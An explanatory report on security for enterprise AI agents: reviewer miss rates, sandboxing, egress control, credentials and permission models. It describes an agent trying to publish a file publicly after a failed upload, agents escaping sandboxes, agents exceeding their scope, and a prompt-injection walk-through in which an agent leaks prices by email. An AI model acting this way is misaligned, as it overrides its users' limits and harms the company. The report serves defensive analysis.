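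At a 0.4% rate of wrong blocks, a run with 200 harmless actions has about a 55% chance of at least one wrong block, if the errors are independent. After a wrong block, Claude usually finds another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the run has no interface for asking, it ends.

An automatic reviewer doesn't remove the need for a safe time-out, because it may still have to ask the user what to do, and nobody would be there to answer during the weekly renewal. Anthropic describes a case among its own staff in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The reviewer blocked this and asked the user what to do next.

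Anthropic argues for auto mode on the grounds that people catch fewer dangerous commands than its reviewer does. It had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, during which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a clear sign of approval fatigue. They caught only six commands that the reviewer missed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to just 89.6%.

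The testers had little reason to be careful, since they weren't working on their own projects. Still, 13.6% is very low. Volunteers in the invoice study by Hossain and colleagues did much better, but half of the requests they saw were harmful. The coding testers faced one dangerous command among many safe ones, which is closer to real use.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

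The rates are different for deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, tried invented attacks on the reviewer before and after Anthropic strengthened it. The reviewer missed 12% of them before the change and 7% after. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic paid for a separate evaluation, made 720 attempts at indirect prompt injection against each model. None succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. Even without the reviewer or other added safeguards, the models resisted nearly all the attempts, with an average attack success rate of 0.09%.

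The reviewer made a bigger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which Trajectory Labs tested in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, OpenAI's version of the reviewer. That is a reduction of about 70%, but 42 attacks still succeeded. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review, which might do better.

Auto mode's worst result comes from a test that deliberately used unclear instructions. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises the experiment, in which researchers gave Claude Code 128 versions of four maintenance tasks, such as cancelling a job or clearing out old files. They varied how specific the request was and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode allowed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond the user's permission and blocked 19.8% of the harmless ones. Some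 actions never reached the reviewer. Among those that did, it allowed 70.3% of the ones that exceeded permission and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

As BestHub notes, this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, since the researchers placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side to find the reviewer's limits. They also used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. But vague requests are common in offices, and a scheduled task repeats the same vague request each time it runs.

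All of these figures come from coding tools. In office work, a reviewer might catch an email to an unknown address, but one that followed Anthropic's design would miss many ordinary mistakes. It would see the user's messages and the proposed action, but not the results of earlier tool calls. If a supplier wrote 51,600 and the agent entered 56,100, the reviewer could not detect the error.

If 1,000 employees each scheduled a weekly task with three writes, their agents would attempt 156,000 writes a year. If 1 in 500 were bad, as in the earlier calculation, that would be 312 bad writes. A reviewer would let through about 53 of them at the published miss rate of 17%, and about 253 at the published rate of 81%. To find out which rate is closer to its own, a company has to test the reviewer on its own tasks, including the vaguely worded ones.

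## Sandboxed cloud execution: what it contains and what it does not

A sandbox limits in advance what the agent's code can reach, whether or not anyone is watching. Unlike an approval, it doesn't depend on a person or a second model judging the action correctly. But the limits apply only to what runs inside the sandbox, and a work agent does most of its reading and writing through connectors, which operate outside it.

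### What a sandbox limits

In the supplier renewal, the agent might write a short script at step 5 to change the price in the contracts spreadsheet. A sandbox can limit that script in five ways:

- **Computation:** how much processor time and memory the script can use, and what it can ask of the operating system. A script stuck in a loop then stops instead of slowing down other people's work.
- **Files:** what the script can read and change. Ideally it gets a copy of one spreadsheet and can't see the rest of the shared drive.
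- **Network:** which other computers the script can contact.
- **Credentials:** which passwords and access tokens the script can use. (A token is a string of characters that a service accepts as proof of permission.)
- **Lifetime:** how long the environment exists, and what is left of it for the next task.

Two products with a "sandbox" can differ on all five properties. On lifetime, *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents on company servers, recommends a new sandbox for each session. If several users share one over time, data or malicious changes from one person's session can affect the next person's.

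The file limit does not protect folders that the user opens to the agent. Anthropic's Claude Cowork ran inside a virtual machine when it launched in January, but users could give it access to whole folders. InfoQ's *Anthropic announces Claude CoWork* (2026) cites user reports that Cowork accidentally "consumed" 11 GB of files during testing, and advises people to make backups before using it.

A sandbox can also make file changes reversible. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a tool that captures a program's file changes, previews them, and then keeps or discards them. Before the real file changed, the preview would show that the faulty script from earlier, which replaced every 48,000 in the workbook, would also alter a second contract.

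### Four forms of isolation

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls memory, files and the network, and other programs must request access to them through system calls. A sandbox runs on a machine called the host. Code that takes over the host's kernel controls the whole machine, so the forms of isolation differ mainly in how much of that kernel the sandboxed code can reach.

| Form | How it works | What it shares with the host | Main cost |
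|---|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | The code runs as an ordinary program, and the kernel refuses certain requests | The kernel and the rest of the operating system | Someone has to write precise rules |
| Container | The code gets its own view of files, programs and network | The kernel | Some set-up for each container |
| Container with a separate kernel layer, such as gVisor | A second kernel, running as an ordinary program, answers the code's system calls | The kernel, but the code can reach much less of it | Slower for programs that make many system calls |
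| Small virtual machine, such as Firecracker or Kata Containers | The code runs on a simulated computer with its own kernel | The hardware and the software that runs the virtual machine | A start-up delay |

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* points out that one flaw in the shared kernel is enough to escape from an ordinary container. Code that takes over the kernel of a small virtual machine controls only that machine. To reach the host, it would also have to break the virtual machine monitor, the program that runs the virtual machine. *SideKernel* (2026) notes that Amazon's cloud runs untrusted code in small virtual machines, as do E2B and Vercel, which sell sandboxes for agents.

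*Tracekit Box* (2026) puts Firecracker's start-up delay in the low hundreds of milliseconds. If a script runs for 50 milliseconds, a 200-millisecond delay makes the job take five times as long, which is why *Sandlock* argues for process restrictions that start in under 10 milliseconds. The delay matters less for office agents, since a user already waiting several seconds for the model won't notice another fifth of a second.

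The order in the table isn't a strict ranking. *SideKernel* treats containers as weaker than small virtual machines, but says process restrictions such as macOS's built-in Seatbelt are harder to compare because the answer depends on the expected attack. The quality of the implementation also matters. A bad script can do more damage in a virtual machine with access to the company's whole shared drive than under a simple process restriction that exposes one file.

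Isolation has also failed in practice. OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environments during a security test in July 2026 and again during training in September, Fortune reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents escaped a secure ‘sandbox’ again last weekend* (2026). Neither incident involved office products.

### Egress control

Egress controls limit which outside addresses a sandbox may contact. Usually, all of the sandbox's traffic goes through a proxy, a program that forwards or blocks each request. The proxy should run outside the sandbox, because malicious code inside the sandbox might switch off a proxy running there.

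Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes a proxy that carries all traffic from a cloud session and that the sandbox can't reconfigure or bypass. The proxy lets through only requests to addresses on an allow list. For organisations on the Enterprise plan, sessions have no network access by default.

Blocking all network access is the safest rule, and the script that edits the spreadsheet doesn't need a network. Other tasks do, for example to download exchange rates or install a software package. Data could leave the sandbox through any address the company allows. If the company allows a file-sharing site so that the agent can fetch documents, code in the sandbox may be able to upload documents to an attacker's account on the same site.

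Finer rules reduce this problem. *Sandlock* can limit the type of web request and the part of a site it goes to, so a company could allow downloads from one folder and block uploads. But whoever writes the rules has to know in advance what each task will need. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of AI coding systems, notes that a fixed policy is often either too strict for the agent to finish its task or so loose that it gives the agent dangerous abilities it doesn't need.

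### Keeping credentials outside

If the sandbox contained the token for the employee's mailbox, any code running there could copy it, including a malicious script from an add-on. An attacker who obtained the copy could read the mailbox from another computer, even after the sandbox was destroyed, until the token expired or somebody revoked it.

Keeping the token in a separate service is safer. The code sends the service a request to search for messages from the supplier. The service checks the request, adds the token, calls the mail provider and returns only the messages. Claude Cowork works this way in the cloud. Connector tokens never enter the sandbox, and the tokens the sandbox does hold expire within hours.

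*Tracekit Box* has a variation for programs that won't run without a token. The virtual machine holds a worthless placeholder. When the program makes a request, a proxy on the host replaces the placeholder with the real token, but only for exact addresses and only in the part of the request where the token belongs. The proxy blocks the placeholder and the real token anywhere else in the traffic it can read. It also removes the token from replies, in case a service repeats it.

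Both designs prevent theft of the credential but not its misuse. Code that can't see the mailbox token can still send an email through the service if the service allows the request. The service also becomes an attractive target because it may hold credentials for every employee who uses the agent.

### Cloudflare's design, step by step

Cloudflare's *Enterprise AI agent workspace* is a reference architecture, a recommended plan that customers can build on the company's cloud services. It brings these pieces together in unusual detail. The supplier renewal would go roughly like this:

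1. The employee sends the request from a web page, a chat program or an email. The software checks who they are and directs the request to their workspace.
2. A stored object that belongs to that workspace alone loads the conversation, tasks, files and earlier consent decisions. Workspaces don't share one agent process.
3. The agent calls a language model through a gateway, which keeps the provider's key, tracks the cost and logs the request.
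4. To read the supplier's emails, the agent calls a tool through a second gateway. This one offers only the tools that an administrator has chosen for the team. It supplies the employee's credentials and logs the call.
5. To change the price, the agent writes code. A short program runs in an environment that exists only for that run, while a job that needs a full command line gets a container.
6. The software saves the finished spreadsheet in a file service that keeps earlier versions.
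7. The chat post and the email go out through the tool gateway, like the reads in step 4.

Cloudflare's rule is to treat the model's output, tool results and generated code as untrusted, and to put controls at the platform's boundary instead of in the code. A bad script can therefore damage its own temporary environment but can't reach the conversation history or the credentials. The agent also can't change the company's shared skill library, so an injected instruction can't rewrite the guidance that colleagues' agents load.

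The workspace itself is permanent, though. If a malicious email has entered the conversation history, discarding the environment where the code ran doesn't remove it, and the next task in that workspace may start with the same text in its context. A company could reduce this risk by starting a new conversation for each task, but it would lose some of the continuity that the design is supposed to provide. Cloudflare gives no test results for the design.

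### What Microsoft discloses about Cowork

When Microsoft announced Copilot Cowork in March 2026, it said the agent runs in a ["protected, sandboxed cloud environment"]. The rest of the sentence is about convenience, namely that tasks can keep going as the user moves between devices. *(Co)work in Progress* (ilyagrebnov, 2026), Microsoft's release log for the product, repeats the wording without adding to it.

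Cowork runs on the infrastructure of Power Apps, Microsoft's service for building business applications. A routing service sends each user to a regional server, according to Microsoft's network guide for administrators. Cowork can access mail, files and calendars on the user's behalf, but it can't open files stored on the user's device. According to Microsoft's administration guide, it follows the same rules as the rest of Copilot on where it stores data.

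The network guide also lists the addresses that a company's firewall must allow so that employees can use Cowork. This is not a list of the addresses that code in Cowork's sandbox may contact.

None of these documents gives the details needed to assess the five limits: the form of isolation, whether each task gets its own environment, how long an environment lasts, which outside addresses its code can reach, and where the connector credentials are kept.

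According to Microsoft's page on code interpreter, the Copilot feature that writes and runs Python programs, every run starts in a fresh virtual machine, which the system destroys when the session ends. The machine allows no network traffic in or out, and quotas limit its time, processor, memory and disk use. Microsoft lists the products that the page covers by name, and Cowork isn't explicitly among them, so the page doesn't establish that Cowork has the same protections.

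The most specific description of Cowork's network limits comes from a third party, PromptArmor. Its *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* reports a weakness that let code get around the sandbox's intended block on network access. The weakness was disclosed to Microsoft on 24 June 2026 and mitigated by 19 August.

A customer can check a little of this itself by asking Cowork to run code that requests a harmless page on the customer's own website, then looking for the visit in the site's logs. A failed request would show that the sandbox blocked that address on that day. Other routes might still be open, so a company with sensitive data should still ask Microsoft for written answers.

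### Cloud or local execution

Microsoft made its case for the cloud by comparing Copilot Cowork with Anthropic's product, which at the time ran on the user's computer. *Microsoft unveils Copilot Cowork agents built on Anthropic's AI* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Jared Spataro, who markets Microsoft's AI products for work, as saying, "We actually don't work locally, and that's a feature, not a bug." He called Anthropic's tool "fantastic" but said it lacked access to company data in the cloud and raised security concerns in large deployments. Microsoft's version runs within the customer's own Microsoft 365 environment, where the company's data protection terms already apply.

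The argument for running the agent in Microsoft's cloud is strongest for a company that keeps nearly everything in Microsoft 365. Its emails and spreadsheets are already on Microsoft's servers, so running the agent there doesn't send them anywhere new. A cloud agent also keeps working when the laptop is closed. The argument is weaker for a company whose contracts are on its own servers or in another firm's cloud.

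The comparison is also out of date. As recently as June 2026, Anthropic described both the agent loop and the code as running on the user's device. Claude Cowork now runs in the cloud by default too, though some existing users still have local sessions.

| | Cloud session | Local session |
|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | In a sandbox on Anthropic's servers | Directly on the user's computer |
| Generated code | In the same sandbox | In a Linux virtual machine on the computer |
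| Files on the computer | Only folders that the user has connected, through the open desktop app | Only folders that the user has connected |
| Company network | Out of reach by default | Depends on the organisation's network settings |
| When the computer is off | The task continues without local files | The task can't continue |

In a local session, only commands and generated code run in the virtual machine. The agent reads and writes files and fetches web pages outside it, where the application checks the agent's permissions but no separate kernel isolates these actions. If the virtual machine fails to start, the file and web tools still work. In the cloud, the agent loop also runs inside the sandbox. Each session gets a new sandbox, which Anthropic destroys when the session ends.

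Even when the agent's code ran locally, the text it read had to be sent to the model in the cloud. A Duke University (2026) post about a crash in the early version explains that the virtual machine ran on the Mac while the model ran in Anthropic's cloud. Losing the connection partway through a task could leave the two out of sync.

The best argument for local execution is control over storage. A company can set up the desktop app to use the company's own access to a model, for example through its existing cloud provider. Anthropic says the app then sends conversation content only to that provider and stores it only on the local machine, except when an optional feature for remote sessions is in use. In an ordinary cloud session, Anthropic's servers process any local file the agent opens. Local execution can also be faster with very large files.

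Running an agent on a laptop is risky because the laptop holds the employee's personal files and is often connected to the company's internal network. The cloud sandbox can't reach private addresses by default, but one flaw in the cloud service could affect many customers at once.

Anthropic warns that a company's endpoint detection tools, which watch computers for suspicious activity, can't monitor code running in either the local virtual machine or the cloud sandbox. The company would have to rely on the records Anthropic provides.

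Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* says that people with the new combined version of Claude can't run tasks locally, while others can still choose between local and cloud execution when they start a session. Administrators can turn off cloud sessions for their organisation. GitHub (2026) offers both local and cloud sandboxes for its coding agent, which seems sensible since customers keep their data in different places.

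### The browser exception

Copilot Cowork can also work outside its cloud sandbox. When a task needs a website, Cowork can open a hidden tab in Microsoft Edge on the employee's own computer. The tab uses the employee's existing sign-ins, so the agent can reach the same sites as the employee, "no more and no less" in Microsoft's words.

The feature is off until an administrator enables it, and each user has to accept a notice before their first browser task. It was generally available by August 2026. For the renewal, it would let the agent download the latest invoice from the supplier's billing portal, even if the portal has no connector.

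Microsoft says that passwords, cookies and session tokens stay on the device and don't go to Cowork's servers. Like the separate credential service, this protects them from theft while letting the agent use them. A sandbox in Microsoft's cloud can't limit what the agent does on a website where the employee is already signed in.

For browser tasks, Cowork instead asks for approval, follows the company's lists of allowed, blocked and view-only sites, and records each task in the audit log. The view-only list is particularly useful here because it would let the agent read an invoice in the supplier's portal without letting it accept new contract terms.

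Web pages are also a common source of indirect prompt injection. Claude Fable 5.1 resisted attacks better when it acted through tools than when it operated a screen, so a connector is probably safer where one exists.

Claude has a similar exception. A cloud session can use the desktop app to reach the browser, connected folders and other programs on the user's computer. So these agents can act on the employee's device even though their code runs in the cloud by default.

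### An email through a permitted route

Suppose an attacker has taken over the supplier's mailbox and hidden an instruction in one of the messages, telling the agent to include what the company pays its other packaging suppliers. The agent reads the instruction at step 2, finds the prices in the contracts spreadsheet at step 4, and follows it.

If the agent wrote a script to send the prices to an unknown server, egress control would block the connection. But the agent can instead put them in the reply at step 7. It calls the email connector, the connector's service adds the employee's credentials, and the mail provider delivers the message to the attacker. Every part works as its designers intended, and no code escapes the sandbox or steals a password.

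The sandbox limits what generated code can reach, but in the renewal only the spreadsheet edit might use such code. The searches, the chat post and the email are connector calls, and even the edited spreadsheet usually has to go back to the shared drive through a connector. PromptArmor reported a similar problem in May, a file exposure in Cowork that came from combining abilities that were harmless separately.

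The "no network access" setting in Claude Cowork can mislead administrators because it restricts only the sandbox's own traffic. Connector calls happen on the server side, outside the sandbox, so the agent may still be able to send email.

### Whether egress rules and gateways close the gap

A defender of sandboxes could reply that this example leaves out half of the design. Egress control covers the code's own traffic, and a gateway covers the connectors. If all outbound traffic passes through one or the other, the company can block whatever it doesn't want.

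Egress control can't do much about the email because it only restricts which computers the agent can connect to. The company has to allow connections to its own mail provider for the agent to send any email, and that provider delivers messages to the real supplier, a competitor or the attacker.

A gateway can do more than the sandbox alone because it receives the name of the tool and its inputs. It could allow email only to addresses on the company's supplier list, without attachments. If that list has 300 addresses, a rule written for this task could cut them to one. An injected instruction to send the prices to a stranger would then fail even if the model tried to follow it.

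The remaining cases are the ones where the recipient is permitted and the content is wrong:

| What goes wrong in the renewal | Sandbox with egress control | Gateway that checks recipients and attachments |
|---|---|---|
| A script sends the spreadsheet to an unknown server | Blocks it | Not involved |
| The agent emails the prices to a stranger | Doesn't block it | Blocks it |
| The agent puts other suppliers' prices in its reply to the supplier | Doesn't block it | Doesn't block it |
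| The reply says 56,100 instead of 51,600 | Doesn't block it | Doesn't block it |
| A script also changes another supplier's price, and the agent saves the file | Doesn't block it | Doesn't block it |

A stricter gateway could catch some of these. It could compare the price in the reply with the price in the spreadsheet, or reject a file with more than one changed row. It could also track where data came from, as CaMeL does, and refuse to send anything from the other suppliers' rows to an outside address. But someone has to write each rule for a particular kind of task, and some rules will block legitimate work. If the supplier's account manager changes jobs, the reply to her successor will fail until somebody updates the list.

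A gateway could also send routine messages to known contacts and hold any that contain an attachment, a new address or a figure from another supplier's row until a person has read them. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, administrators can go further by turning off "always allow", so that every call that needs permission must be approved each time. The employee would then see the reply before it was sent, but would also face again the many requests that make people stop reading them.

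## Whose permissions the agent uses

An agent can't put other suppliers' prices in an email if it can't access them, and its access depends mainly on whose account it uses. With delegated permission, the agent acts as a particular employee and inherits that person's rights. An agent identity instead gives it its own account, with separate permissions and log entries.

### The supplier renewal under each arrangement

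Delegated permission usually starts with a sign-in. The employee signs in to Outlook or Slack and agrees that the agent's connector may do certain kinds of things, such as read mail or edit files. A later request succeeds only if the connector may do that kind of thing and the employee may do it to that item:

```
agent's access = what the connector may do ∩ what the employee may do
```

If the connector may read every file that its user can open, the first term removes almost nothing.

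Microsoft says delegated access lasts only for the request, while an agent's own access is "persistent, accumulative". It also lists a third arrangement, in which the agent acts as an application and uses the permissions granted to that application. No employee's rights limit such an agent, so an administrator has to choose its permissions carefully.

Microsoft offers a special user account for agents that are meant to work like colleagues. *MC1183300* (2025), a Microsoft notice to administrators, describes "agentic users" with their own email addresses, Teams accounts and places in the organisation chart.

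| | Delegated permission | Agent identity |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can open | Whatever the employee can open, if the connector supports it | What someone has shared with the agent |
| Name on the email to the supplier | The employee's | The agent's, if it sends from its own mailbox |
| When the employee leaves | The agent loses access once the company disables the employee's account | The agent keeps working, and someone else has to take responsibility for it |
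| How to stop it | Withdraw the connector's permission | Disable the agent's account |

An agent with its own account can't do step 1 of the renewal without help, because the supplier's messages are in the employee's mailbox. The employee would have to forward them, or the company could ask suppliers to write to a shared purchasing mailbox that the agent can read.

To the supplier, a reply from the employee's address looks like the employee's own commitment to the new price. Anthropic's header identifies emails that Claude sends, but few people look at email headers.

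When an employee leaves, delegated permission fails more safely than a separate agent identity. The weekly renewal stops, which is inconvenient but likely to be noticed soon. An agent with its own identity could keep answering suppliers every Monday under instructions that nobody remembers writing. Even with delegated permission, the company should check connectors to outside services, because a token issued by one of those services may still work after the employee has left.

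### Is an agent safe if it stays within its user's permissions?

Microsoft says that Cowork operates strictly within the user's existing permissions and that this "prevents privilege escalation", meaning that the agent can't gain rights its user lacks. This is plausible as a claim about access, but the risk may still change because employees don't read everything they have permission to read.

Most companies have files that too many people can open, a problem called oversharing. Someone creates a link that works for the whole company because it is quicker than naming the people who need it, or a project ends and its folder stays open to everyone who worked on it. Before agents, oversharing often did little harm because nobody knew the files were there.

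Suppose a manager has written a memo about replacing the packaging supplier next year and has accidentally shared it with the whole company. The employee has never seen it. At step 3, the agent searches the shared drive for the supplier's name, finds the memo and reads it, as the employee could have done. At step 7, it tells the supplier that the company will only need the new price until December.

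VisualSP, a software vendor, argues that Cowork creates no new access but uses every overshared permission "at machine speed". It says that a person decides what to ask about in a chat, but in a longer task the agent decides which information is relevant and fetches it without anyone reviewing each search.

The agent can also combine files that are harmless on their own. A calendar entry for a meeting with a rival supplier, a quotation in a shared folder and a line in next year's budget might together reveal the same plan as the memo. A person could also make the connection, but they would need a reason to look and might spend an afternoon doing it.

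An agent that uses an employee's permissions doesn't cause files to be overshared. Ordinary search tools find overshared files too, and a dishonest employee could already have read them. The remedy is to correct the permissions, which a company should do anyway, and it should do so before turning the agent on. Collab365's *Copilot Cowork reaches GA with SharePoint permission stakes* makes this point about small administration teams, which had time to remove old links and permissions while Cowork was a preview and lost that time when it became generally available.

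Even if the employee had only the permissions the job requires, delegated permission would give the agent far more access than most tasks need. The employee's job requires access to every supplier's prices, so the agent has it too, even when it is writing to only one supplier. This conflicts with the principle of least privilege, under which a person or program should have only the rights that its task requires.

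### The confused deputy

A program can use its legitimate permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) named this problem with a story about a compiler, a program that turns source code into software. The compiler had permission to write in a system folder that held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. When a user entered the name of the billing file as the place to save debugging output, the compiler overwrote the bills. The user had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's rights.

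Indirect prompt injection turns a work agent into a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its permissions for someone who lacks them. An outsider who writes to an employee has no right to open the company's contracts spreadsheet, but the employee's agent does, and instructions in the outsider's message can make the agent use that access. Limiting the agent to the employee's permissions therefore prevents privilege escalation by the employee but not by the outsider, who gains the use of the employee's access.

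The usual fix for a confused deputy is to run each request with the permissions of whoever originated it. In the classic example, the compiler could have checked whether the user was allowed to write to the billing file. This is hard with a language model, which can't reliably determine whose instructions led to a tool call. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made this point in December 2025, when it called language models "inherently confusable" deputies. It advises limiting what the system can do when it handles untrusted content. For example, a model reading outside email shouldn't have access to privileged tools.

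Giving the agent its own identity doesn't remove the problem, and it can also expose restricted information to colleagues. Microsoft warns that an agent with its own access may hold content that some people in a conversation aren't allowed to see, and that without guardrails, anyone who can talk to it might get answers based on all of that content. For example, a marketing employee who can't open the contracts spreadsheet could ask the purchasing department's agent what the company pays for packaging.

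The agent could answer only from files that both it and the person asking may open. In a Teams channel with twelve members, all twelve would need access to those files, which might leave the agent very little to draw on. Microsoft says its own agents "attempt to enforce access checks at runtime". For its Sales Development Agent, software outside the model removes unrelated or sensitive deals from the context before the agent replies to a customer. That is a better design than telling the model not to disclose them, because the model can't reveal information it never received. Microsoft doesn't control how other companies' agents handle access, though administrators can block an agent that lacks the required controls.

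### The move to separate identities

Microsoft and Google have both built systems for giving agents accounts. Every Autopilot has its own identity in Entra Agent ID, Microsoft's sign-in service for agents. Microsoft says each Autopilot also has a named manager, and that the IT department can limit the agent's access or block it at any time. Microsoft's developer documentation lists scheduled tasks and monitoring among the uses of an agent's own sign-in, which doesn't require a user to be present. Microsoft has a separate "on-behalf-of" sign-in for work that a user delegates to an agent.

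Google made its Agent Identity generally available in July 2026. Clark (2026) says in *What’s new in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* that Agent Identity enforces least privilege, removes dormant credentials and ties access to the environment where the agent runs, so a stolen token is less useful.

The main benefit of a separate account is that a company can give the agent narrow rights without changing the employee's. For the renewal, the agent might need to read the purchasing mailbox, edit the contracts spreadsheet and post in one channel. If the agent misbehaves, the company can disable it at once while the employee keeps working. Anyone investigating a wrong price can also see that the agent changed it, if the logs distinguish the two accounts.

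Giving an agent its own account doesn't guarantee any of this. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. Respondents could name several arrangements. In 36% of organisations, agents had their own identities, while 31% let them act under a person's identity and 43% used shared accounts, which make it hardest to work out who did what. But when asked how an agent's access was typically determined, only 18% of respondents said by the agent's own permissions. Some organisations seem to have given agents their own identities without separate permissions.

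Aembit, which sells identity software for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The summary also slightly overstates the results. It says 68% of organisations "cannot clearly distinguish" between what agents and people do, but the figure includes everyone who didn't say they could do so "very clearly".

An agent's permissions also tend to accumulate. Any user can forward an email to an agent or share a file with it, and Microsoft notes that the agent might later refer to that content when it answers someone else. If colleagues share three files a week and nobody removes any, the agent can open more than 300 after two years, which creates an oversharing problem of its own. Clark quotes an engineer at the retailer Best Buy who says the company had struggled with abandoned service accounts and "permissions that kept growing over time". He expects Agent Identity to help,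 but Google published his comments and presumably chose a customer who favoured the product.

Companies also have to manage the accounts. Microsoft tells customers to expect "thousands, maybe millions" of agents and says that manual oversight won't be possible. If a company with 1,000 employees gave each one an Autopilot, and checking an agent's permissions took ten minutes every quarter, the checks would take about 670 hours a year. Automated rules can find an account that nobody has used for 90 days, but they can't easily determine whether an active agent still needs the contracts spreadsheet.

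### Who answers for the agent

With delegated permission, there is an obvious person to ask about an action, even if that person didn't know it was happening. With separate identities, the company has to appoint someone. Microsoft defines three roles in Entra Agent ID:

- An **owner** handles the technical side, such as settings and credentials. This role is optional.
- A **sponsor** is accountable for the agent's purpose and for whether it should continue to exist. Every agent identity must have at least one when someone creates it.
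- A **manager** is the person the agent reports to in the organisation chart. This role is also optional in general.

The "named manager" that Microsoft promises for each Autopilot therefore has less power than the title suggests. Under these rules, a manager can request access for the agent but can't modify or delete the agent, while a sponsor can disable it. In an emergency, an employee who is only the manager would have to find a sponsor, an owner or an administrator, so a company would do well to give both roles to the same person.

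An agent identity can have up to 100 sponsors, including groups whose members all have a sponsor's rights. Having several sponsors helps when one is on holiday, but if 100 people are accountable for an agent, there may in practice be nobody who takes responsibility for it.

When a sponsor leaves, sponsorship automatically transfers to that person's manager, according to Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization*. This keeps a sponsor on record, but the new sponsor may not know about the role. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that without additional workflows the agents "silently transfer". The workflows can email the manager and any cosponsors about the change. Without that email, the head of purchasing could become accountable for the weekly renewal and not find out until a supplier complains.

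Baron's respondents disagreed about who is responsible when an agent does something unintended. Of them, 28% named the security or IT team, 25% the developers, 18% the business or product owner, and only 6% the user who had started the task. Another 15% didn't know.

### How often agents exceed their permissions

The best-known figure comes from another Cloud Security Alliance survey. Its April 2026 press release, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations*, reports that 53% of organisations have had AI agents exceed their intended permissions. The survey received 445 responses from IT and security professionals in September and November 2025. Zenity, which sells security software for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire.

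According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), the page that presents the full report, the 53% said that this happens "occasionally or sometimes". Another 8% said never. The remaining 39% must have answered something else, which could be "often" or "don't know", so 53% isn't the total share of organisations with this problem. In the press release, Zenity's chief executive called violations "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", which counts everyone who didn't answer "never" and wrongly describes occasional violations as routine.

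"Intended permissions" is also vague. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) defines a scope violation as an agent going beyond its task, authority or access boundaries. Its example is a purchasing agent that is supposed to suggest suppliers but emails one to ask for a quote. That agent may well have had permission to send email. If respondents understood the question this way, many of the violations didn't break any access control, and confining an agent to its user's permissions wouldn't have prevented them.

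The true rate could be higher or lower than the survey's figure. Only 16% of respondents were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to agents, so some violations probably went unnoticed. But people who answer a security survey may be unusually worried about security, and the sponsor benefits from alarming results. The survey also predates Copilot Cowork and covers agents of every kind, from IT support to customer service. It's reasonable evidence that agents often do more than their companies intended, but it doesn't measure how often this happens per task or in any current product.

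A third survey by the same association, which the security company Token Security commissioned, found that 82% of organisations had agents they hadn't known about (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). The Paypers, a trade publication, reports that only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. When an agent exceeds its scope, 38% of respondents require a person's approval, 24% require a log entry and 11% block the action automatically. The most common response therefore relies on human approval, which is less reliable when reviewers are tired.

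### What governments ask for

NIST, the American standards institute, applied least privilege to software long before work agents existed. Its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, extends the principle to "processes acting on behalf of users", which describes an agent with delegated permission well. American federal agencies must follow the catalogue, and many companies do so voluntarily. NIST's work on agents is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how organisations should identify agents, limit their authority and trace their actions. The paper proposed a project and invited comments but set no requirements.

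In their joint guide, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the NCSC and its partner agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States advise organisations to give each agent its own verified identity, the narrowest access its task allows and credentials that expire quickly. They also advise organisations to begin with low-risk tasks.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published a voluntary framework for AI agents in January 2026. It favours giving each agent a unique identity linked to an accountable person or department. When an agent works for a particular user, its permissions shouldn't exceed that user's.

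Delegated permission complies with Singapore's upper limit but doesn't by itself give the agent a separate identity or confine it to its task. Autopilot has a separate identity, and whether its access is narrow depends on what people share with it.

A company that followed this guidance closely would give the renewal agent an account that can read the purchasing mailbox, edit the contracts spreadsheet and post in one channel. Those rights would expire with the contract. The agent could still read what other suppliers charge, because permission to open a spreadsheet normally covers the whole file. To prevent that, the company would have to move the packaging contract into a separate file.

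## Data governance: labels, leak prevention, logs and retention

An account with narrow permissions limits what an agent can read, but not what happens to the information afterwards. Suppose a company classifies its contracts spreadsheet as confidential and bans supplier prices from channels that outside contractors can read. An agent opens the spreadsheet with an employee's permissions, and the employee approves a post containing supplier prices in the team's channel. Every check passes, but the post breaks the rule because a contractor joined the channel last month.

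Approval and access checks miss this because the same figures fall under different rules in different applications. An encrypted spreadsheet opens only for certain people, while a chat post is ordinary text that the whole channel can search. The agent also produces new copies of the data in the files it creates, the transcript of its conversation and the logs. A company therefore has five separate things to ask about any piece of data:

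1. May the agent use it at all?
2. May it leave the application or the company?
3. Does a new file keep the classification of the files it came from?
4. Is there a record of what the agent did with it?
5. How long does each copy last, and where is it?

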